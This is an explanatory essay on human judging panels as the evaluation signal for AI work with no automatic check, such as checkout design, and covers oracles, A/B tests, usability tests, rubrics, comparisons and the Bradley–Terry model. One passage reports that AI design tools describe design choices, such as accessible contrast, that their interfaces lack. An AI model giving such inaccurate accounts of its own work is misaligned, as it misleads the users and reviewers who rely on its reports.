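# Human panels as the evaluation signal for AI work that no automatic check can judge

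## What an evaluation signal is, and what it means to lack an automatic check

An evaluation signal is any score, ranking or verdict on an AI system's output that people use to compare systems, decide whether to use the work, or train a model. A computer program can supply the signal for much of this output, for example by running code a model has written or checking a proof line by line, and returning a pass or a fail. But nobody has written software that reliably determines whether an essay is worth reading or an app is pleasant to use, so for work like this the signal has to come from people. A person who gives such a verdict is a judge, and a panel is a group of judges whose separate verdicts on the same work the organisers combine into one result.

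Product design is one kind of work that no automatic check can judge. It covers the user interface (UI), which is what appears on the screen, and the user experience (UX), which is what using the product is like. Suppose a retailer asks two AI systems to design the checkout screens of its shopping app, including the basket, delivery address, payment form and confirmation. Each system returns a full set of screens. Someone then has to judge which set is better and whether either is good enough to ship. These are separate judgments, because the better set may still not be good enough.

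If the retailer had asked only for the function that adds up the basket, the work would be easy to judge. A programmer writes a unit test, a small program that feeds the function a known input and compares the result with the known right answer. For example, three items at £10 each with a 10% discount must come to £27. The test runs in milliseconds and gives the same result every time. A mathematical proof in a formal language is even easier to judge, because a proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, regardless of how elegant the proof is. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. A procedure that reliably separates good outputs from bad ones is called an oracle. Unit tests come close to being an oracle for the basket function, but the checkout screens have no oracle.

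### Where the word "oracle" comes from

The term "test oracle" comes from software testing. William Howden introduced it in 1978, according to *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues. In "On Testing Non-Testable Programs" (1982), Elaine Weyuker disputed the usual assumption that a tester always has an oracle available. She called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if one exists in theory but working out the correct output is too hard in practice. This covers many useful programs, because people often write a program to compute an answer they do not know.

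Barr and colleagues formally define a test oracle D, which takes a record *a* of what a tester did to a system and what the tester then observed, and returns true (acceptable) or false. They compare it with an imaginary oracle G, the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer. D is sound if everything it accepts is right (D(*a*) implies G(*a*)), and complete if it accepts everything that is right (G(*a*) implies D(*a*)). In general, no test oracle can be both. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Cem Kaner, who taught software testing, calls the two failures a miss, when the tester wrongly believes the program has passed, and a false alarm, when the tester wrongly believes it has failed. He concludes that an oracle is only a tool that helps someone decide, and that it will sometimes point to the wrong decision.

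People who build tests for AI systems tend to want more than that. In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) draws on Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, and recommends that every task come with a program that is all but certain to catch errors and to accept correct solutions. This amounts to asking for both soundness and completeness. Bercovich also offers a rough test of whether a task is clear enough to check. If the task description is good and two experts each write a checking program from it, any solution that passes one program should pass the other.

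The checkout fails this test badly. One designer's program might require that a customer can pay without creating an account, while another's might require that the delivery charge appears on the first screen. Many reasonable designs would pass one and fail the other. A longer brief could settle both points, but not the ones nobody thought to write down, which include much of what the retailer is paying for. Bercovich advises rejecting such tasks, and gives "make this game more fun" as an example.

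In Weyuker's cases a right answer usually exists but nobody knows it, whereas the retailer's checkout may not have a single right answer. *UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025), a benchmark of AI tools that build websites and apps, starts from the premise that aesthetic quality has no single objective ground truth. It defines design quality as the probability that a professional designer prefers one layout to another when asked "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?" On that definition a large enough panel of designers cannot be wrong about which site is better, because its preference is what "better" means. Barr and colleagues note in a philosophical aside that one could hold that human oracles are simply correct, but that this makes correctness a subjective human assessment. The retailer may not want to accept that. If what matters is whether shoppers complete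 their purchases, designers can be wrong about it, however many the retailer asks.

### Partial checks

Even without an oracle for the whole, programs can check some aspects of a piece of work. In an app, a program can compute the colour contrast between text and background, press the "pay" button to see whether an order goes through, enter a card number with a digit missing to see whether the form rejects it, and detect a crash. Each of these is a partial check, an automatic test that settles one aspect of quality but not the quality of the whole.

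Partial checks can be very accurate on what they cover. Jung and colleagues cite FrontendBench, a set of automated tests of web pages whose results matched experts' verdicts about 90% of the time, but they add that this agreement concerns specific behaviours of the interface, not overall taste. Checks can fall short even on seemingly simple properties. *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark of desktop tasks built around hard-coded checks, includes work in the diagramming program Draw.io. A checker can read from the file that two boxes, their labels and a connector exist, but it is hard to establish whether the arrow visibly joins the right two boxes in the intended way without looking at the picture.

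In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei gives a website on the scale of Instagram as an example of something slow to build but quick to check, since any layperson can soon see whether it works. It takes longer to find out whether a hurried shopper notices the delivery charge before typing in a card number, or trusts the page enough to type the number at all. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming by instructing an AI model, lists an interface's fidelity to the design intent among the things that look acceptable on inspection but take a lot of work to audit properly. One person's quick glance is therefore a weak substitute for an automatic check, which is the first reason to use a panel.

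### Three uses of a signal

Judges can give a verdict by choosing the better of two outputs (a pairwise comparison), giving one output a number (a rating), or working through a written list of criteria (a rubric). The best form depends largely on what the verdict is for.

One use of an evaluation signal is to rank systems, which is all UI-Bench does. Its 194 judges, who had professional experience in design, web development, research or related work, made 4,075 comparisons between sites that ten AI tools had produced from the same kind of client brief. They were not shown which tool had made which site. The top tool won 67.5% of its comparisons and the bottom one 38.9%. A judge's strictness matters little for ranking, because a severe designer who would ship neither of two checkout pages and a lenient one who would ship both can still agree on which is better. But a ranking only shows how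 the systems compare with each other. Jung and colleagues included no human-made designs, so they make no claim about whether even the winning tool reaches a professional's level.

Deciding whether to accept the work requires that fixed point, and judges who put it in about the same place. The severe designer and the lenient one, who agreed earlier, now give opposite answers. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this sort at the research group Epoch AI. AI models were given tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design, and the results were graded by the standard Epoch expects of employees. The best two models met 65% of the rubric items on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task had a person submitted it. Asked for a graphic and shown many examples of Epoch's style, Claude Fable 5.1 crammed so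 much into the chart that it no longer communicated well, while Epoch's own designer produced a clean and simple one.

In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of general capability. None met the employee standard, so a high rank on that index is little evidence that a model will meet it. However, Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

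Training makes the heaviest demands. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on in this way:

- everyone agrees what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
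- the result of the check tracks real quality closely;
- the check can rank solutions by how good they are, beyond a bare pass or fail.

A panel looking at checkouts can supply the last of these but struggles with the rest. If a judge needs five minutes to compare two sets of screens, and a training run needs 100,000 comparisons, judging each pair just once would take over 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) describes the cost of such evaluation as a strict bottleneck on how far developers can scale this stage of training. Errors also do more damage in training than elsewhere. If the judges all like large photographs too much, their ranking of two finished checkouts will be slightly off, but a model trained on their verdicts will learn to use large photographs.

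### Agreement, reliability and validity

Agreement, reliability and validity all describe how good a signal is, and people often confuse them. Agreement is how often judges give the same verdict on the same work. If four designers out of five prefer the first checkout, they agree fairly well. Reliability is how far the result would stay the same if the retailer repeated the exercise with five other designers, or with the same five next week. Validity is how accurately the result measures the intended quality, which for the retailer is presumably how well the checkout serves its customers.

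Judges can agree and all be wrong. Suppose all five designers choose the first checkout for its calm, spacious layout, and five more would choose it too. Agreement and reliability are then as high as they can be. But if the layout looks calm because it hides the delivery charge until the last screen, where customers see it and give up, the verdict is still a poor guide to what the retailer wanted to know. A panel's result can also be reliable when its judges agree only weakly. If designers split 60 to 40, a single judge's verdict is of little use to the retailer, but a panel of several hundred would produce roughly the same split each time.

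Validity is the hardest of the three to establish because it requires a measure of quality independent of the judges' opinions, and judges are usually used because no such measure is available. Some researchers accept this and rely on agreement alone. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, for example, tests how well AI models choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) say in *TASTE* that they have to treat human judgement as the ground truth for the work that is hardest to verify. Because humans often disagree, the benchmark includes only pairs on which experienced researchers tended to agree, and estimated agreement with the final labels is 77%. This is a sensible way to get a steady target, but it cannot show that the preferred proposals would have led to better research, because nobody carried them all out.

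### Why the matter is pressing

AI systems now take on work long enough that judging the result is a job in itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of software tasks that take a person around 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to tell models apart.

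In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues that added longer and more open-ended tasks. It found continued exponential growth in some capabilities but weaker results where the work called for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task the models had to devise new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The tasks come from AI research, and none is a design task. The comparison also doesn't establish that the missing automatic check caused the weaker results, since work that calls for judgement may be harder for models for other reasons. But it fits Wei's account that models improve fastest on work that is easy to check.

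The same preference for easy checks shapes the tests people use to judge how capable AI is. Wei observes that nearly all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties on the list above. According to *VADE* (2026), a paper on generating professional tasks for AI agents, many task builders who cannot verify a task by running it narrow the task until they can check it, by turning it into multiple choice or asking for a single value. Others keep the long document a professional would write, but trust a reference answer from the same process that wrote the task. OpenComputer's finished benchmark leaves out 17 tasks that its hard-coded checks could not fully verify.

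Each of these choices is defensible on its own, because a benchmark with unreliable grading is not much use. Together they mean that published scores describe the checkable part of the work and, as *Vibe Coding* argues, overstate what the systems deliver on the rest. The size of the uncheckable part varies by occupation. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out professional tasks, says that the evidence needed to accept a finished job depends on what the job produces: software and data analysis usually yield something that one can run or reproduce, while law, finance and healthcare mainly yield an answer or a professional judgement.

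## Which kinds of AI work need human judges

No automatic check can judge a checkout design, a short story or a business plan, but the reasons differ, and they determine what could support or replace a human judge. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides tasks into fully verifiable, ideally verifiable and unverifiable ones. The division is useful in theory, but the unverifiable group mixes cases that have little in common. For example, it may be clear to everyone in five years whether a business plan worked, but waiting won't settle whether a logo is elegant.

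### Four reasons a cheap check may be missing

A task with many valid solutions can still be checked automatically, unless nobody can say what the good solutions have in common. Thousands of different checkouts could satisfy the retailer's brief, so a program that compared each one with a model answer would reject nearly all the good ones. But a program can instead test for properties that every good solution shares. Programmers can write a sorting function in countless ways, for example, and the test only checks whether the output is in order. *Veritas* (2026), a system for generating checks of AI agents' work, requires the writer of a check to ask, before adding a requirement, whether a correct answer done in a different but equivalent way would still pass, and to drop or relax the requirement if it wouldn't.

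Quality may also depend partly on how people respond. A joke that makes nobody laugh has failed, however well constructed it is. In *Usable but Conventional*, Romero, Wiese and colleagues (2026) asked 92 students, nearly all of them in computer science, to rate ten prototypes of a teaching application without telling them which five came from AI tools. On a scale from −3 to +3, one AI-made prototype scored +1.5 for being easy to use and −1.1 for being "leading edge". Several of the human-made prototypes showed a similar gap, so the result is weak evidence about AI in particular, but it shows that an interface can be usable and still bore people. A program can count the clicks a task takes, but whether an interface is boring depends on the person viewing it. This problem is greater for fiction. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that creative work has to be both good and new, and that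 any verifier for it only approximates a judgement of quality. Using such a verifier to pick the best of several stories raises the expected quality but doesn't guarantee a good story.

Sometimes the true outcome comes late or is expensive to observe. To find out which of two research proposals is better, a funder could pay for both and wait three years. Business strategies are harder to compare this way, because a company can usually follow only one. Its results also depend on competitors, interest rates and luck, so they may not show whether the strategy was good.

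Finally, checking may need skilled inspection, where all the evidence is in the work itself but only someone with training can read it. *One note in three* (2026) looked for errors in the clinical notes that three AI systems write from conversations between doctors and patients. Its verification step confirmed 32.2% of the suspected errors in doses but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. A dose can be checked against the transcript, but spotting an omission requires a view of what a good note would have contained. Some of the suspected omissions were probably false alarms, so the gap isn't due only to the difficulty of checking.

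Most real tasks combine these reasons in different proportions. Designing an online checkout involves all four: many different designs would work, shoppers' reactions are part of the quality, repeat purchases take months to show up, and it takes a designer to notice that the address form will confuse customers who live abroad. A logo's quality depends mainly on how people respond to it, and a judge can take it in within seconds. A novel's quality also depends on readers' responses, but a judge needs a day or more to read it, so a panel is far more expensive. A research proposal needs human judges mainly because its outcome comes late and assessing it takes expertise. Whether the reader enjoys it hardly matters.

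Whether a task needs human judges depends on the purpose of the output as well as its type. Software can check a 3D model of a machine bracket by measuring its dimensions and simulating the load it will bear. But a 3D model of a game character has to look right to players, and an experienced artist has to inspect whether the elbow will fold properly when an animator bends the arm.

### The argument that design needs human judges

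The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A design is good to the extent that it serves the people who use it, and this includes how it feels to use.
2. No program can work out from the screens alone how well a design will serve them.
3. Someone therefore has to observe how people respond, or predict it.
4. Observation is too slow or expensive for most decisions about a design.
5. Only people can predict the responses well enough.
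6. Most decisions about a design therefore need human judges.

This conclusion has to be weaker than the common claim that only people can judge design, because watching what shoppers do is also a way to judge a checkout, and it doesn't require asking for anyone's opinion. The starting point is also open to dispute. If quality is whatever designers prefer, as in UI-Bench, human judges are necessary by definition and the rest of the argument is redundant.

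The claim that only people can predict the responses is empirical, and better AI models could make it false. A/B tests and usability tests cast doubt on the claim that observing the responses costs too much, and automatic checkers cast doubt on the claim that programs can't work out quality from the screens.

### Measuring behaviour with A/B tests

In an A/B test, the retailer shows one version of the checkout to half of its visitors, chosen at random, and another version to the rest, then compares how many in each group buy. Because chance alone decides who sees which version, a difference too large to be luck must come from the design. Kohavi (2022), in *Raise the Bar on Shared A/B Tests*, gives a simple formula for the number of visitors each version needs:

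n = 16σ² / δ²

Here σ² is the variance of the outcome and δ is the smallest difference the retailer wants to detect. The 16 comes from two conventions, a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p).

Suppose 5% of visitors buy and the retailer wants to detect a 10% relative change, such as a rise to 5.5%. Then σ² is 0.0475, δ is 0.005, and each version needs 30,400 visitors. Kohavi prefers a stricter 1% threshold for false positives, which raises this to 45,600. Because the formula squares δ, detecting a change half as large takes four times as many visitors.

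Large companies have this kind of traffic. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) reports that a single test at Bing, Google or LinkedIn commonly reaches over a million users. A shop with 1,000 visitors a day would need about two months to reach the 60,800 visitors in the example. Smaller tests can work if the effect is big. *Monte Carlo Power Analysis for Small-System A/B Trials* (2026) simulated tests of a newsletter and found that 300 to 400 users per version were enough to detect an odds ratio of 1.5. In the checkout example, that ratio would mean purchases rising from 5% to about 7.3%.

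Effects that large are rare in mature products. According to *The Imperfections of A/B Testing* (Kohavi, 2024), Microsoft ran 20,000 test treatments a year, and none ever improved its main measure by more than 12%. A new shop with a bad checkout has more room for improvement than a mature product like Bing, but it can't count on an effect large enough to detect.

The length of a test matters too. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Typical tests last between three days and three months, while the outcomes companies care about take quarters or years to appear. Most participants thought that short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions. The paper cites an analysis of 200 Netflix tests in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision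 after two months in 95% of cases, though two months is still shorter than the quarters or years those outcomes take.

The known reversals also matter for design, because many involve things that attract people at first and put them off later. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above the comparison group's after three months. A checkout that pressures shoppers into buying a warranty might do better in a two-week test but lose customers over the year. The participants also warned that the short-term version of a measure can be a poor guide for new products and radical changes, which could easily include a checkout that an AI system has designed from scratch.

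Page views and similar counts are often only indirect measures of user experience, as Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *EVALIGNUX*. *From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found generally weak associations between how well people complete a task, how efficiently they do it and how satisfied they are. A retailer that measures only completed purchases may therefore learn little about how efficiently customers shopped or how satisfied they were.

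A/B tests are least useful at the start of a project. Product Talk's *A/B Testing* explains that a team has to build something before it can A/B test it, and that the result shows which version wins but not why. The team behind the UK government's website reached a similar conclusion in *Using A/B testing to measurably improve common user journeys* (2017), and kept doing user research alongside its tests.

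Comparing AI systems requires even more traffic. On the assumptions above, a live test of ten AI tools would need 304,000 visitors for the checkout brief alone. Someone would also have to review all ten checkouts first and decide which were fit to show paying customers, so the test would still depend on a human judge. Researchers are exploring whether AI models could replace the visitors. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) warns that predicting long-term outcomes this way requires two inferences, from the model's clicks to people's clicks and from people's clicks to later outcomes.

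An A/B test is usually better evidence than a panel when a product has plenty of traffic and the change is small. Kohavi, Tang and colleagues report that about two-thirds of the promising ideas their companies built failed to improve the measure they were meant to improve, which gives some reason to doubt that experts can predict which ideas will work. A giant retailer choosing between two button labels can easily test both on its customers, so it has no good reason to use a panel. The case for human judges is much stronger for small shops, early concepts and large batches of AI output.

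### Watching people with usability tests

A usability test needs far fewer people. A researcher asks typical users to do a task, such as buying a pair of shoes, and watches where they hesitate, go wrong or give up. The test also works on an unfinished design, such as a clickable mock-up or even a set of paper screens.

In *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, Nielsen (2000) estimates the share of usability problems n users will reveal as 1 − (1 − L)ⁿ, where L is the share one user reveals. L averaged 31% across the projects Nielsen studied, so five users should find about 85% of the problems. Nielsen recommends three rounds of five users, with a redesign after each, over a single round of fifteen, because a redesign can fail to fix old problems and introduce new ones. The formula assumes that users are similar, so a shop that serves both teenagers and pensioners should test three or four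 of each.

A group of five users can also miss many problems by chance. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 people and drew random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems and others only 55%. Every group of ten found at least 80%, and every group of twenty at least 95%. *Developing and Applying a Usability Testing Methodology for a Website*, a tutorial based on a site for stroke survivors and their carers, suggests 10 to 12 users for formal tests and four or five for informal ones. A handful of users is enough to find problems to fix, but it is weak evidence that no serious problem remains.

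Small usability tests are poor at ranking designs. If four out of five people complete a purchase with one checkout design and three out of five with another, the retailer has learned almost nothing about which is better. The researcher also has to decide whether a participant's pause meant confusion or interest, and how serious each problem is. These decisions require expert judgement, so a usability test gives judges better evidence but doesn't replace them.

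### What automatic checkers can settle

Partial checks of a design usually rest on a published standard. The web accessibility guidelines, for example, give a formula for colour contrast, and at the usual level ordinary text needs a ratio of at least 4.5 to 1. *Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the main tools. Axe-core and Lighthouse test accessibility and performance against published web standards, and Aalto Interface Metrics computes perceptual measures such as visual clutter. *DesignEvo* (2026) adds OwlEye, which detects display failures, and MotorEase, which checks the size and spacing of touch targets for people with motor impairments.

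Programs can check whether a page has enough contrast, whether its buttons work, whether it fits on a narrow phone screen, and whether it loads quickly. They can also detect when a picture has no text description for blind users, though it is harder to tell whether an existing description is good. None of these checks determines whether the steps come in a sensible order.

Automatic checks are still worth running before any judge sees the work, partly because AI design tools' explanations of their own output are unreliable. Imteyaz and colleagues examined 120 interfaces from five tools that explain their design choices as they work. Roughly 25% of the stated choices were missing from the interface, as were 34% of those about how it should function. For example, an explanation may list "accessible contrast ratios" that the interface lacks. A program can catch this in a second, while a judge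 who trusts the explanation may miss it.

A property can be easy to compute and still be a bad guide to quality. Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, put 16 automatic measures of web pages through four tests before using them to train a model:

- the measure had to agree with expert designers on at least 85% of the pairs of pages it could tell apart;
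- its score had to fall when someone introduced a single relevant defect, and recover after the repair, in at least 90% of cases;
- it could prefer a page built to game it over one that experts preferred in at most 20% of cases;
- it had to give nearly the same result when repeated.

Only 7 of the 16 measures passed. The requirement about gaming is needed because a page can score well on one measure, which rewards a consistent set of spacings, by making every gap the same size. That destroys the grouping that shows readers what belongs together, so the researchers paired the measure with another that falls when this happens. Their procedure also relies on a panel of three to five senior designers to decide which measures to trust, so the automatic checks here depend on human judgment.

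Automatic checks are also limited when a judgment depends on context. Sawicki, Leś and colleagues (2026), in *Qualitative Evaluation of LLM-Designed GUI*, had three experts assess 27 mock-ups made by AI models from early 2025. The experts gave yes-or-no scores for whether each requested element was present and whether the text was readable, and used a five-point scale for aesthetics and user needs. Some of the apparently factual items caused problems because nobody had told the experts how interactive the mock-ups were supposed to be. A dead button is acceptable in a picture of an interface but a critical fault in a working prototype, so a program could have found every dead button without being able to determine which ones mattered.

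Programs therefore still can't judge a whole design from its screens, but they can judge a growing number of its parts. Inexpensive automatic checks can reject broken work so that human judges can focus on the rest.

### How the boundary moves

Work that needs human judges can later become automatically scorable, as happened recently with choosing experiments. *TastyBench*, a project on measuring research taste, separates strategic taste (which problem to work on) from tactical taste (how to solve it). In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) found a way to score much of tactical taste without asking anyone's opinion.

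Each of TasteVal's eight tasks sets a problem in AI research, such as curating training data, and ends in a numerical score. The model under test, called the "Researcher", describes in words which experiments to run. A second AI model, the same in every run, writes the code, runs the experiments and reports back, so that the Researcher's coding ability doesn't affect the result. The Researcher can use one Nvidia H100, a high-end chip, for 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coding model and budget. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

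The measure is a "compute multiplier", which is the chip time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the chip time the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert's final score took 40 hours and the model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2. Someone with good taste in experiments wastes fewer of them and so uses less computing time. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

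Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick outcomes, where scoring typically takes under ten minutes, and measured those outcomes rather than writing a program to judge an experiment from its description. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark covers whole research proposals, whose outcomes take much longer to arrive, so Baig and colleagues had to rely on researchers' preferences.

This approach only covers problems with a quick and clean score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and interim scores from the models on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, measured against experts who had been able to see their scores. With so few tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant. TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem, which may be the more important half of research taste. And it can't show how models would do at inventing something new, since none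 of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature.

Other researchers are trying similar conversions. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) scores models on which direction they choose at forks in long engineering and research tasks. The average accuracy of fourteen models ranged from 36% to 58% depending on the type of fork, and research forks were not consistently harder than engineering ones.

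Some design work can now be checked automatically too. Choubey and colleagues use a program to damage a good web page, such as by reducing the contrast, and ask a model to repair it. Since they know which design principle the program broke, they can test whether the repaired page follows it, and any correct repair earns full credit. Automatic measures of the page make up 80% of the initial scoring weight for these repairs, but only 20% when the task is to build a page in a named aesthetic style. The rest comes from rubric scores and comparisons by AI models.

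Late outcomes look like the easiest obstacle to remove, because spending money or choosing a suitable problem can produce the outcome sooner. The need for skilled inspection is slower to remove, because experts must first manage to write down what they look for. The need for people's responses is the hardest to remove, since even a perfect prediction of them would have to be checked against people from time to time. Each entry below lists the main reasons first.

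| Task | Why a cheap check is missing | Available partial checks | Who can judge the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout or other UX design | People's responses; many valid answers; late outcome; skilled inspection | Contrast, touch targets, overflow, working buttons; A/B test after launch if traffic allows | UX designers, with evidence from target users |
| Logo | People's responses; many valid answers | Legibility at small sizes, printing in one colour, similarity to registered logos | Brand designers and the client's customers |
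| Short story or novel | People's responses; many valid answers | Length, spelling, copied passages | Editors and regular readers of the genre |
| Chart for a report | Many valid answers; people's responses | Plotted values match the data, labels present, text doesn't overlap | Editors or designers who know the readership |
| Research proposal | Late outcome; skilled inspection | Cited works exist, budget adds up | Researchers in the same subfield |
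| Next experiment on a fixed problem | Late outcome, unless experiments are quick | Final score and computing time used, as in TasteVal | Researchers, where no quick score exists |
| Business strategy | Late outcome; skilled inspection; many valid answers | Arithmetic, sources of market figures | Managers and investors who know the industry |
| 3D model of a machine part | Skilled inspection | Dimensions, closed surfaces, simulated strength | Mechanical engineers |
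| 3D character for a game | People's responses; skilled inspection | File size, number of polygons, gaps in the surface | 3D artists, animators and players |
| Clinical note | Skilled inspection | Doses and names match the transcript | Clinicians, ideally including the one who saw the patient |

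## Ways of putting the question: comparisons, scores and rubrics

A retailer that needs people to judge its checkout designs has to decide what to ask them. It can ask them to score each design out of ten, give them a rubric, show them two designs and ask which is better, or have them rank several. These formats take different amounts of a judge's time and are prone to different errors.

### Rating scales and rubrics

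A rating scale is quick, and it works even when there is only one design to judge. But judges have to decide for themselves what each number means, so two designers who think equally well of a checkout may give it a 7 and a 5. If a lenient designer scores one AI tool's checkouts and a severe designer scores another's, the first tool can come out ahead even if its checkouts are no better. A judge's scale can also drift, so that after twenty weak designs the next one gets a higher score than it would have if the judge had seen it first.

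A rubric replaces the single number with several criteria and describes what earns each score. For the checkout, panelists might give up to five points each for how clearly the page shows the total price, how easily shoppers can correct a mistake, and how consistent the screens look. The retailer then learns which design scored higher and what to fix.

Judges can apply the same written criteria differently. *Dear DfE… Show Your Workings* (2025), from the British higher education think tank HEPI, describes a study in which 28 markers graded the same programming assignments. On some criteria, their agreement was close to random. English exam boards have tried harder than most to prevent this. *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) reports that the boards write detailed mark schemes, train their markers, and check each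 marker's work by including essays that senior markers have already marked. The results have still been less reliable than the boards hoped.

A rubric can also give worse work a higher score, even when everyone applies it perfectly. The total is usually a sum of points, so a checkout that hides the delivery charge but has good typography and spacing can outscore a plainer one that shows the charge, if the rubric has no criterion for hidden charges or gives it few points.

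### Comparisons and rankings

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone argued that people are better at comparing two things than at judging one on an absolute scale. This is partly because a judge's severity cancels out in a comparison. Marking every design down by the same amount leaves the difference between any two unchanged. *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) makes the same point about examiners.

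*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) tested the idea by having five experts judge paintings both by scoring and by comparison. The experts agreed more when comparing, as measured by Kendall's W, in 14 of 15 combinations of painting category and criterion. The gain was largest for overall quality and smallest for the use of colour, which suggests that comparing helps most where a rubric is vaguest. Five experts are a small sample, but the result for overall quality is relevant to design panels because that is usually what they have to judge.

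But a comparison yields little information. The retailer learns that a judge preferred the second checkout but not why, and a designer can't do much with that. Asking for a one-line reason after each vote helps, though it takes more time.

Ties also complicate comparisons. Suppose 100 judges compare two checkouts, 36 prefer the first, 24 prefer the second and 40 see no difference. If the organisers force a choice and the 40 guess, the first checkout wins about 56% of the votes. Counting each tie as half a win for each side, an option in the design benchmark *FigmaEval* (2026), also gives 56%. Discarding the ties gives 60%, which exaggerates the difference. A tie option also shows how many judges saw no difference.

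The most serious limitation of comparisons is that they can't establish whether anything is good enough. No More Marking, a company that has run comparative judgement for about 2,000 schools, had this problem with mock exams. On a question worth 40 marks, the best pupil in the group gets 40 by definition, however weak the group. The company therefore has teachers mark a small sample, typically six or seven scripts each, with the official mark scheme, and shifts the whole scale to fit those marks. A retailer could similarly compare all its designs and then ask a few senior designers which ones they would ship.

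Ranking extends comparison to more than two pieces of work. Putting ten essays in order gives a result for all 45 possible pairs. In Walland and Benton's study, this took markers about 31 minutes, while 45 separate comparisons at their average of 3.65 minutes each would have taken nearly three hours. But the 45 results are not independent, because a marker who misreads one essay can get up to nine of them wrong.

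Walland and Benton compared the formats on English essays by 16-year-olds, using 150 essays for each method and 15 experienced markers. They also tried "levels-only" marking, a simpler rubric in which markers choose a level for each of two criteria but not an exact mark within it. As an outside check, they correlated the results with the same pupils' marks on a similar essay in another exam.

| Method | Judgements per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation with the other essay |
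|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mark scheme | 1 | 149 | not measured | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| Levels only | 1 | 52 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Levels only | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Ranking in packs of ten | 3 | 153 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Pairwise comparison | 4 | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Pairwise comparison | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Three quick levels-only marks did about as well as ten comparisons in half the time. The reliability figures come from different formulas, so they are only roughly comparable, and the differences in correlation between the three new methods were not statistically significant. Still, the study suggests that comparison isn't always the better method. Comparing essays is slow because the judge has to read two of them, and each takes minutes. Comparing logos should be much faster, since a judge can take in two of them in seconds.

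### The Bradley–Terry model

A panel's comparisons produce a list of wins and losses. Win rates alone can mislead, because one design may have faced weaker opponents than another. The usual solution is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, which gives each design a strength *s* and uses the difference in strength to predict how often one beats another:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_a − s_b)))

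If the strengths are equal, the formula gives 50%. Turned around, it converts a win rate into a gap in strength:

s_a − s_b = ln(P / (1 − P))

So if checkout A beats checkout B in 70% of comparisons, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Leaderboards often use the Elo scale from chess, which multiplies the gap by 400/ln 10, or about 174. On that scale A is 147 points ahead.

With many designs, a computer searches for the set of strengths that makes the observed results most probable. The organisers can then rank designs that were never compared directly. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats a third checkout, C, 70% of the time, the two gaps in strength add up to 1.69, and A should beat C about 84% of the time. Not every pair has to be compared, as long as some chain of comparisons links every design to every other. The strengths have no natural zero, because adding the same number to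 all of them changes no prediction.

The model assumes that a single scale explains the results and that the judges broadly share it. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons, mostly from education. Among these, tastings of coffee, ice cream and pizza gave reliability below 0.8 even though each sample appeared in more than 100 comparisons, probably because the judges had different tastes.

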